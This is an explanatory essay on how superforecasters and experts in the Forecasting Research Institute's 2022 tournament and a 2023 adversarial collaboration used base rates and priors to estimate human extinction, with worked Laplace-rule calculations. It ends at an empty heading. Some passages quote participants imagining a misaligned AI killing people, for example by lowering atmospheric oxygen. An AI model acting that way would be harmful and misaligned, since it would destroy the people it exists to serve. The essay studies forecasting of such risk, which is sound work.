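# Base rates and status-quo priors in superforecasters' estimates of human extinction

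## What are base rates and status-quo priors, and who are the superforecasters?

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. A status-quo prior is a starting assumption that present conditions will persist or change only slowly. Forecasters rely on both to estimate the probability of a future event, and both work well on ordinary questions. They are harder to apply to human extinction because it has never happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, asked superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions) how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. Their median answer was 1%, compared with 6% among specialists in nuclear war, pandemics, AI and similar threats.

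### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a well-known story about base rates in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that around 40% had never finished, and that he could recall none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated their own team slightly below average. Yet Fox's own estimate, written minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as the others. The team continued with the project and took eight more years to finish.

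The teams that Fox remembered make up a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, in this case the 40% failure rate. Forecasting from such a record before looking at the details of the present case is called taking the outside view. The team had taken the inside view by forecasting from a causal account of its own case, including the chapters already written and the speed of work so far. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two approaches. The inside view failed here because nobody can list in advance the illnesses and bureaucratic delays that will slow a project, whereas the record of other teams already reflects such problems.

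Choosing the reference class takes judgment. Fox compared the team with other curriculum teams, but he would have gotten somewhat different numbers from textbooks in general or from all committee projects. The choice hardly mattered for the curriculum, since any sensible class would have given a discouraging estimate. It matters more for extinction, because some of the proposed classes suggest a high risk and others a low one.

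A prior is the probability a forecaster starts from, before weighing the evidence in question. It can come from a base rate. A status-quo prior often has a looser origin, since someone can believe that the world changes slowly without having counted anything. The starting point matters a great deal. Suppose two people agree that a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of some event by ten. If one started at 0.1% and the other at 10%, they end at about 1% and 53%. The gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to about 52, even though they agree about the evidence.

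### How superforecasters earned the name

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services, launched a forecasting programme. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, the programme was based on the premise that the pooled judgments of many people would beat those of individual forecasters, including trained experts. The political scientist Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with a team of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the team won easily in a field of more than 25,000 forecasters and even outperformed the intelligence agency's own analysts.

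The project named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. It also trained people to think in probabilities and combined their answers with an algorithm, but *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* attributes the largest effect on team accuracy to the selection of good forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) gives a reason to doubt that the top 2% were merely lucky. Across three seasons, prediction markets and ordinary polls were equally good at identifying people who went on to forecast well in polls, so the skill carried over from one format to another.

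In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe how superforecasters typically work. They begin with the outside view and then adjust for the particulars, usually in small steps. Suppose the question is whether a certain president will leave office within six months. If leaders in similar countries leave at a rate of about 10% a year, the forecaster starts near 5%, then moves up for a split in the army or down for a recent election win. A reader of the news tends to start from the split in the army. The first approach did well in tournaments because many questions were about whether something would change before a deadline, and most things do not change in six months. Simply predicting no change can be hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that,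 on the first 38 questions to resolve from the institute's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change.

Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 looks ahead roughly 130 times as far. Tetlock and others found some evidence that experts can beat simple extrapolation of base rates on certain slow-moving political questions over 25 years, although with far less accuracy than over two. But nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a span, as the institute's own *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledges.

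A good tournament record is little evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1-in-100 danger from a 1-in-1,000 danger. The Good Judgment Project used the Brier score, which in its simplest form squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). If the event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001, and one who said 0.1% receives a penalty of 0.000001. That difference is negligible next to the penalties forecasters receive on ordinary questions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made a related point in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

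### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. To address these problems, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's posts, including Hadshar's on the AI results, reverse these two figures. But the table in Hadshar's post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

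Participants debated 59 questions, by the count in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Everyone had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also got a random share of 45 shorter-run questions. The work went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and all revised their forecasts.
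3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and could update once more.

Participants also explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words by Karger's estimate, and good explanations won prizes. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, the institute rewarded long-range forecasts by "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more the closer they came. Within both groups, those who scored best this way gave lower estimates of risk. This only weakly supports the low estimates. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they are a small social group whose members have talked about forecasting for years.

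In these results, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction is the death of all humans or a fall in world population below 5,000. The table below gives the medians for 2100. In rows on a single cause, "experts" means specialists in that cause.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
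| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* stresses that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. As a ratio, though, the gap on extinction is nearly as large for nuclear weapons (more than sevenfold) as for AI (about eightfold). People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. Both facts suggest that the groups disagree partly about how fragile the world is in general, and not only about AI.

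Whatever prior the superforecasters began with, they expected the risk of extinction from AI to rise, so they were not simply extending a flat record. Their median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The 2050 figure is 300 times the 2030 figure. With a fixed risk per year, it would be only about three and a half times as large, roughly in line with the years elapsed.

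The expert figures in the table should be read with some caution. The 3% comes from only 29 AI specialists. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out at a much higher rate, leaving 39 experts and 72 superforecasters among the 111 people who completed all four stages. One reader of the announcement guessed that the experts who took part and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, which would raise their estimates.

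Both groups' estimates of very small probabilities are shaky. "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the extinction estimates by six orders of magnitude. In a reply to readers of the announcement, an institute employee expected a weaker effect on superforecasters, who handle probabilities all the time, but said this was a personal opinion. Each group's ranking of the risks probably deserves more trust than its exact figures, such as 0.38%.

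Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of argument, even though participants were paid for persuasive arguments. They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation of their views when any embarrassing test is far off. As evidence for the second explanation, they report that the most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

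### The adversarial collaboration

Several readers of the XPT results thought the two sides might disagree because they had not talked enough. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this idea on a smaller scale with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

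The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a set of texts arguing that AI is dangerous. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. Each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for "cruxes", which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their opinions most.

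The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept world population under 1 million or annual world output under $1 trillion for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to that small drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. The study's best crux would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of skeptic and concerned participant.

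The institute had picked the skeptics for their low estimates, so these medians do not describe superforecasters in general. The skeptics' first answers ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, a proportionally wider spread than the gap between the two groups' medians. Several of them thought their own figures were alarmingly high. The skeptics' median probability of a bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including severe harms short of extinction, was 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group.

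Rosenberg and colleagues point to the two groups' different starting assumptions to explain their disagreement. The skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant the end of less intelligent ones. Failure to listen and different expectations for the next few years explain little of the disagreement.

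Fox's team went wrong by ignoring a record that Fox himself knew, and a forecaster who starts from humanity's long survival is trying to avoid the same mistake. But Fox had seen many curriculum teams, whereas nobody has seen a species build machines more capable than itself. The superforecasters' low figures may therefore reflect either good use of the past or too much trust in it.

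## Which priors do superforecasters state when they forecast extinction?

Superforecasters' written reasons for their low estimates mostly fall into four kinds: humanity has never gone extinct; people are numerous, scattered and adaptable; technology and institutions change slowly; and earlier predictions of doom, or of imminent human-level AI, failed. The first is the closest to a base rate, though it contains zero extinctions. The rest are mostly causal claims and analogies, backed by a general sense of how things tend to go.

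Much of the evidence comes from the XPT. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, explains that each team combined its members' notes into a "team wiki" containing the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, arguments for any lower and higher forecasts that members found plausible, and the main disagreements. By then the teams included both superforecasters and experts, so an argument in a wiki may have come from either group. The arguments for low forecasts probably came mostly from superforecasters, who made up more than half of the people answering the extinction questions and gave lower forecasts than the experts.

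Rosenberg and colleagues quote participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration under pseudonyms, and readers can usually tell which camp a speaker belonged to. But there were only 11 skeptics, and some of the clearest statements of the skeptical view come from people who reject it, because a closing survey asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides.

### Humanity has never gone extinct

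The argument from frequency is that if an event has not happened in a very long time, it probably happens rarely, so its chance in any one century is small. Team 341, for example, wrote that killing nearly everyone was very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most common base rate for nuclear catastrophe among XPT forecasters was zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as a single event. Some excluded the Second World War as an exception, which made the count zero. One team noted that such choices could change the final estimate by a factor of ten or more.

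Five superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Anyone who thinks extinction is possible has to choose some small positive number. For nuclear catastrophe, some forecasters used the rule of three, a formula for the highest rate that still fits a record with no cases. Others described no method, and the institute found no consensus. The record therefore helps explain why the estimates were low, but not why the median was 1% instead of 0.01%.

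Superforecasters and experts agree about extinction risks when they can count past events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids and solar flares, at 0.004%, and that superforecasters gave almost the same figure. Before the tournament, he had thought that experts might overestimate every small risk, but this result is evidence against that. The two groups disagree about nuclear war and AI, where forecasters have much less history to use.

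Superforecasters did not simply project humanity's long survival into the future, either. The XPT also asked in what year humans would go extinct, and Williams reports a median of 15,000 for superforecasters and 6261 for experts. Both dates are early for a species that has already lasted hundreds of thousands of years. Under a constant yearly risk, a 50% chance of extinction by the year 15,000 would mean a chance of about 0.4% by 2100. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 1%, so as a group they seem to have regarded this century as more dangerous than the average future one. (The comparison is rough, because it sets the median answer to one question beside the median answer to another.)

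### People are numerous, scattered and adaptable

Many teams argued that almost any disaster would leave survivors somewhere. This causal claim matters a great deal because the XPT counted humanity as extinct only once fewer than 5,000 people remained. Team 344 pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the rest of the world. A team discussing nuclear war noted that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer. Team 337 also cited human ingenuity and a "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions".

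Some teams argued by analogy. One expected some people to survive a nuclear war, as many mammals survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and to start again at a Neolithic level. Team 343 compared remote communities, such as those in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, to raccoons. It thought an AI at war with its human rivals would have no reason to exterminate either, because neither would threaten it. This argument depends on the AI's goals as well as its capabilities.

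The forecasts on nuclear weapons give an idea of how much this belief lowers the estimates. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of nuclear extinction at 0.074%, so they expected roughly one catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction. Specialists in nuclear risk gave 8% and 0.55%, or about one in 15. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for catastrophe and about seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some forecasters doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter.

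Participants with higher forecasts replied that an AI would not have to hunt people down. Team 338 imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without concern for anything that breathes. The team also expected advanced AI to invent technologies that nobody has yet thought of. The skeptics treated their confidence as something evidence could change. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that one of their strongest cruxes was whether, in 2030, a panel of superforecasters would expect a technology capable of causing human extinction to exist by 2100. He took this to mean that they see the world as resilient and know of no easy way to kill everyone at present.

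### Technology and institutions change slowly

Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration often said that people underestimate how long it takes "to adopt a completely new functionality," as Ash put it. Blake recalled many predictions that a new technology would eliminate an old one, which instead persisted because people were attached to it or still found it useful. Ash also suggested that anything that will be widely available by 2030 should already have the beginnings of a consumer market, a test that virtual reality might pass but humanoid robots would not.

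These are appeals to frequency, though nobody counted the cases. The low extinction estimate also depends on how long extinction would take. James, another skeptic, thought it would take a long time to build an AI far more capable than people, longer for it to become misaligned (to acquire goals its makers did not intend), and longer again for it to kill everyone. He said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

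The skeptics were not slow-change thinkers about everything. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that this would happen by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about what would follow:

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
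| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |

The two groups' forecasts for growth did not overlap. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 11.2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 15%. The skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to keep needing people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and expected robots to lag behind software. Others thought deployment might cost too much or societies might decide against it.

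The XPT produced a similar pattern with a larger group. Superforecasters expected an advanced AI system modestly later than AI experts did, by 2060 rather than 2046. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters gave only a 2% to 3% chance of 15% annual growth before 2100, compared with 25% among the AI experts. The superforecasters mainly expected AI's effect on the world to be slow, and its invention less so.

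The pace of change also affects whether people can respond to danger in time. Team 337 reported that its optimists expected regulation to develop if AI became a risk. Blake thought humans had a "far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group supposed. Expecting institutions to adopt AI slowly is compatible with expecting them to restrain it in time if slow adoption gives people time to notice the danger and act. But the two expectations are then not independent reasons for a low estimate, since a rapid spread of AI would undermine both.

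Even with this assumption, the skeptics saw considerable long-term risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broad set of bad outcomes, from extinction to a lasting fall in well-being. The median skeptic gave a 7.6% chance of one happening before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group's figures were 35%, 3% and 1%. A forecaster can therefore give a low figure for 2100 and still be seriously worried about AI, if they expect the trouble to come later.

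### Earlier predictions failed

XPT teams often cited the past record of AI forecasting as a reason for caution. Team 336 mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose bold claims about imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) had not come true. Team 340 wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" and that people should be skeptical of their forecasts. In Team 342, two members argued for giving little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, partly because of his record of incorrect predictions. Blake gave the example of Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived.

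This argument resembles a base rate of failed predictions, but none of these participants said how many predictions they had in mind or what share had come true. They drew an analogy between today's forecasters and earlier ones who were wrong. That is a reason to distrust a source, which is weaker than a reason to think the event unlikely. Someone who ignores Yudkowsky altogether should return to the estimate they held before reading him, not a lower one. AI forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Team 344 cited results from a 2022 tournament in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks.

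Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought this reason mattered a great deal. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He understood their view, because anyone following AI through news headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with the great breakthrough always about 30 years away. But McCluskey thought the AI industry had quickly switched from overstating its progress to understating it, which is unusual for an industry. Skeptics also reminded him that the internet had added less to economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted.

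McCluskey's main success was with someone who could not see how an AI would ever understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that other doubts like this never came up. If he was right, some of the people who talked generally about hype had specific technical objections that an expert could have answered. But he saw only a small part of the tournament, and he was describing people he had failed to persuade.

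### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both camps in the adversarial collaboration agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something smarter than itself. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these outlooks "default-success" and "default-failure". People with the first outlook ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and people with the second ask what would have to go right for it to survive.

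Whether a claim is extraordinary depends on the prior, and the two groups disagree about the prior, so the maxim cannot settle this. They also had somewhat different situations in mind. The concerned group was describing a world that already contains AI far more capable than people, which most skeptics did not expect until long after 2100. A skeptic could accept much of what the concerned group believed about such a world and still give a low probability of extinction this century. Gus, a skeptic, thought there was a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and suspected that a few other skeptics would find that high.

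Expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. After the XPT, a survey asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, in the form of cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was still only 1%, up from the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI without it. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%.

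The concerned group mainly complained that the skeptics relied on base rates that no longer applied. Pascal, one of its members, wrote that base rates would be of little help if AGI made the economy grow by 15% a year. Wesley told Blake that comparisons with past cases are less useful in this domain than they usually are in forecasting, so he preferred to argue about AI directly. He later added that different reference classes give different priors, so anyone should be wary of starting from an extremely confident position. Blake, a skeptic, put the complaint most sharply, writing in the closing survey that the skeptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates". Blake also criticised the concerned group there, so the remark was probably meant to present the other side's case rather than to concede it.

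The concerned group also used base rates, starting from the many species that died out after humans arrived. One member lowered their estimate during the project after learning more about how often that had happened. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics "felt anchored" on a world that usually changes slowly, but said he meant this as neither praise nor blame. He first described the skeptics' world as continuous and the concerned group's as discrete, then decided that "slow-moving" and "fast-moving" were more accurate.

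The two sides also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Karger remembered an expert in the XPT who based a forecast on the work of Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his estimates of existential risk. A superforecaster replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs", an opinion rather than evidence, and the exchange didn't resolve their disagreement. Gus was highly skeptical of thought experiments after discussing them at college. Many skeptics also distrusted any argument for extinction that required many steps.

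The skeptics and the concerned group each expected to learn more from changes of mind on their own side. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would have become worried about AI by 2030. The median skeptic expected to learn nothing from whether alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, would change their minds by then. The concerned group ranked that question second. This may not be mere loyalty, since people could reasonably assume that those they trust would change their minds only because of new evidence, but it makes it hard for either group to correct the other.

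### Do the stated reasons produce the numbers?

Someone may arrive at a low number by instinct and then look for reasons to support it. The wikis cannot rule this out. It is more plausible because people's estimates for different risks are correlated, even though the arguments about nuclear winter have little in common with those about whether an AI would want to harm people. A broader attitude to the world's fragility may therefore come before the particular arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why some people rely on theory and others on reference classes, but suggest that training, personality and social incentives may play a part.

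These priors could be part of that broader attitude. A belief that societies are resilient and change slowly would lower estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The agreement about asteroids fits this reading, since both groups had a physical record and did not need to rely on such a belief.

The published reasons are also an incomplete record of what superforecasters thought. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that some participants wrote much more than others and that it has no record of arguments they didn't write down. Its staff then chose from millions of words the arguments that seemed most frequent or influential. McCluskey worried that rewarding people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts would discourage them from using evidence that was hard to put into words. Some of the most dismissive superforecasters never took part. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris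 that three had declined his invitation because they thought the experts were simply wrong and did not expect to enjoy the questions.

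## How can a probability be drawn from an event that has never happened?

The superforecasters' most basic argument is that humanity has never gone extinct. On its own, that record gives a base rate of zero, which would make extinction impossible. To get a small positive probability, a forecaster has to add an assumption, and the shorter the record is, the more that assumption affects the estimate.

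### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the best-known solution in the 18th century. If an event has happened S times in n trials and the forecaster knows nothing else about it, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (S + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen on the next trial. For an event that has never happened, this is 1/(n + 2), so after ten trials without a case the chance is 1 in 12.

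Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the reasoning with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball across a table, draws a line where it stops, and then rolls n more balls, which all stop to the right of the line. The next ball can stop to the left of the line only if it ends up further left than every ball so far. Counting that ball, there are n + 2 balls, and each is equally likely to be the furthest left, so the chance is 1/(n + 2). The line's position stands for the unknown probability of the event. The first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere, so every value of that probability was equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

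Laplace used the rule to estimate the chance that the Sun would rise the next day. Given 5,000 years of sunrises, the odds in favour were about 1.8 million to one. But as Arbital points out, people who know how the Sun works have no reason to start by treating all rates as equally likely. Laplace's rule is for a forecaster who has only the record. The same objection applies to using it for extinction, because forecasters there also know something about threats such as asteroids or nuclear arsenals.

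The rule also needs a list of trials, but time does not come divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want to know the chance of ten more quiet years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They have the same data, so they should not disagree. As the decade is cut into smaller and smaller pieces, the answer approaches 1/2, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit.

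The same result follows if we assume a constant hazard rate λ, the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

1. The chance of going T years without the event is e^(−λT). At a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, for example, the chance of getting through a century is about 90%.
2. Give every possible rate the same weight at the start. After T years without the event, each rate keeps weight in proportion to e^(−λT), so high rates lose almost all of theirs. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are T·e^(−λT).
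3. The chance of another t years without the event is the average of e^(−λt) over all the rates, using those weights. It comes to T/(T + t).
4. The chance that the event does happen in the next t years is the remainder, t/(T + t).

Under this formula, an event that has not happened in T years has an even chance of happening in the next T years, and its probability approaches certainty as the forecast period grows. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that every rule of this kind assumes the event will happen eventually.

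### What the formula gives for 2100

The table below gives the chance of extinction over the 78 years from the XPT to 2100, for four starting dates. The last column uses another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates (in proportion to one over the square root of the rate) and changes the formula to 1 − √(T/(T + t)).

| Record without extinction | T in years | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
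|---|---|---|---|
| Since our species appeared | 200,000 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Since farming began | 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Since industry began | 250 | 24% | 13% |
| Since nuclear weapons | 77 | 50% | 30% |

Every row uses the same fact, that humanity is still here, yet the top and bottom figures in the uniform column differ by a factor of about 1,300. The formula can't show which starting date is right. Counting from 1945 assumes that nuclear weapons changed the risk so much that earlier years no longer count, while counting from 200,000 years ago assumes that they didn't change it at all.

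The superforecasters' 1% estimate corresponds to a record of about 7,700 years without human extinction, a little shorter than the history of farming. Nothing in the published reasons suggests that they derived it from such a record.

In the bottom row, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Humanity would have had a 46% chance of surviving from 1945 to 2022 at the higher risk and a 99% chance at the lower one. Survival therefore multiplies the odds of the safer hypothesis by about 2, a multiplier called the Bayes factor. A forecaster who began with even odds would still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 18%. Over 200,000 years, the evidence overwhelmingly favours the safer hypothesis, and even at 1 in 10,000 a year the chance of lasting that long is about 2 in a billion. Changing the prior still halves the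 figure in the top row, but a change from 0.04% to 0.02% would hardly alter anyone's view of the danger.

Sevilla and Erdil also consider a prior that has the same form whether the forecaster measures time in days or in centuries. This is a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the rate, but it gives an event that has never happened zero chance of ever happening. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd, although five superforecasters gave that answer for extinction by 2100. To avoid a zero, they add one imaginary event to the record, which gives t/(T + t) again. The Jeffreys prior amounts to adding half an event. To get 1% from the 77-year record, a forecaster would have to add about a seventieth of an extinction, and no general principle justifies that fraction. Anyone who gives a low figure for a new danger must be relying on other knowledge about it.

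The method fails completely for a danger that does not exist yet. Nobody in 2022 had lived with AI more capable than people, so T was zero, and t/(T + t) is then 100% for any period. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast, or when a forecaster has good reason to expect a long wait.

### The natural extinction rate

The 200,000-year record is most useful for natural dangers, because our ancestors faced them too. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together. The record is evidence about unknown natural dangers as well as known ones, because humanity survived both. Adding up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and so on would leave out any danger that nobody has thought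 of.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rely mainly on the ages of fossils. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. Fossils found more recently in Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though their skull shape may be more primitive. The researchers took 200,000 years as a cautious figure and calculated how likely humanity was to last that long at different constant rates of extinction. The chance is one in ten at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and one in a million at 1 in 14,000 a year. They concluded that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Starting from the appearance of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

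The rule of three, which some XPT forecasters used for nuclear catastrophe, is the same calculation with a threshold of one in 20. It puts the highest plausible annual rate at about 3/T, where T is the number of years without the event. For 200,000 years, that is 1 in 67,000 a year. For the 77 years of nuclear weapons, it is 3.9% a year, which gives a 95% chance of catastrophe over 78 years, so this upper limit rules out almost nothing.

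Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with evidence that does not depend on human survival:

- Even the highest estimate they cite for a typical mammal, 1.8 extinctions per million species in a year, is well below the limits from the 200,000-year record.
- *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000.
- The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.
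- Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years.

Large volcanic eruptions seemed to be the only exception, since by one recent estimate they happen every 17,000 years. But most of them would not threaten the whole species. The worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, may have coincided with a sharp fall in the human population. That theory is controversial, though, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

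The table shows the yearly limits as chances over 78 years, beside the superforecasters' medians. The medians come from Hadshar, who labels the natural figure "non-anthropogenic" risk.

| Extinction by 2100 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Natural causes, near-certain limit (1 in 14,000 a year) | 0.56% |
| Natural causes, probable limit (1 in 87,000 a year) | 0.09% |
| Natural causes, probable limit from the genus *Homo* | 0.009% |
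| Superforecasters, natural causes | 0.0043% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 0.074% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, any cause | 1% |

Superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from natural causes was well within what the record allows. Their estimate of 0.0043% is close to the 0.0039% that the continuous form of Laplace's rule gives for two million years without extinction. This could be a coincidence, since some of them may have started from the frequency of asteroid impacts. Their estimate excludes disease, but adding Hadshar's separate figure of 0.0018% for natural pathogens makes little difference.

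The superforecasters' 1% estimate for all causes is more than 200 times their estimate for natural causes and nearly twice the near-certain limit. If humanity had always faced a risk that high, its chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about one in 150 billion. Superforecasters were therefore not extending the survival record to 2100. They disagree with the experts about how much more dangerous people have made the world.

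The superforecasters' estimates for individual causes of extinction add up to only about 0.47%, less than half of their estimate for the total risk. They may have left room for dangers that nobody had asked them about. That would be sensible, since humanity has no long record of surviving unknown human-made dangers that would limit the probability assigned to them. But the institute asked about the total risk separately, and the medians of separate questions do not have to add up.

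### Does the hazard stay constant?

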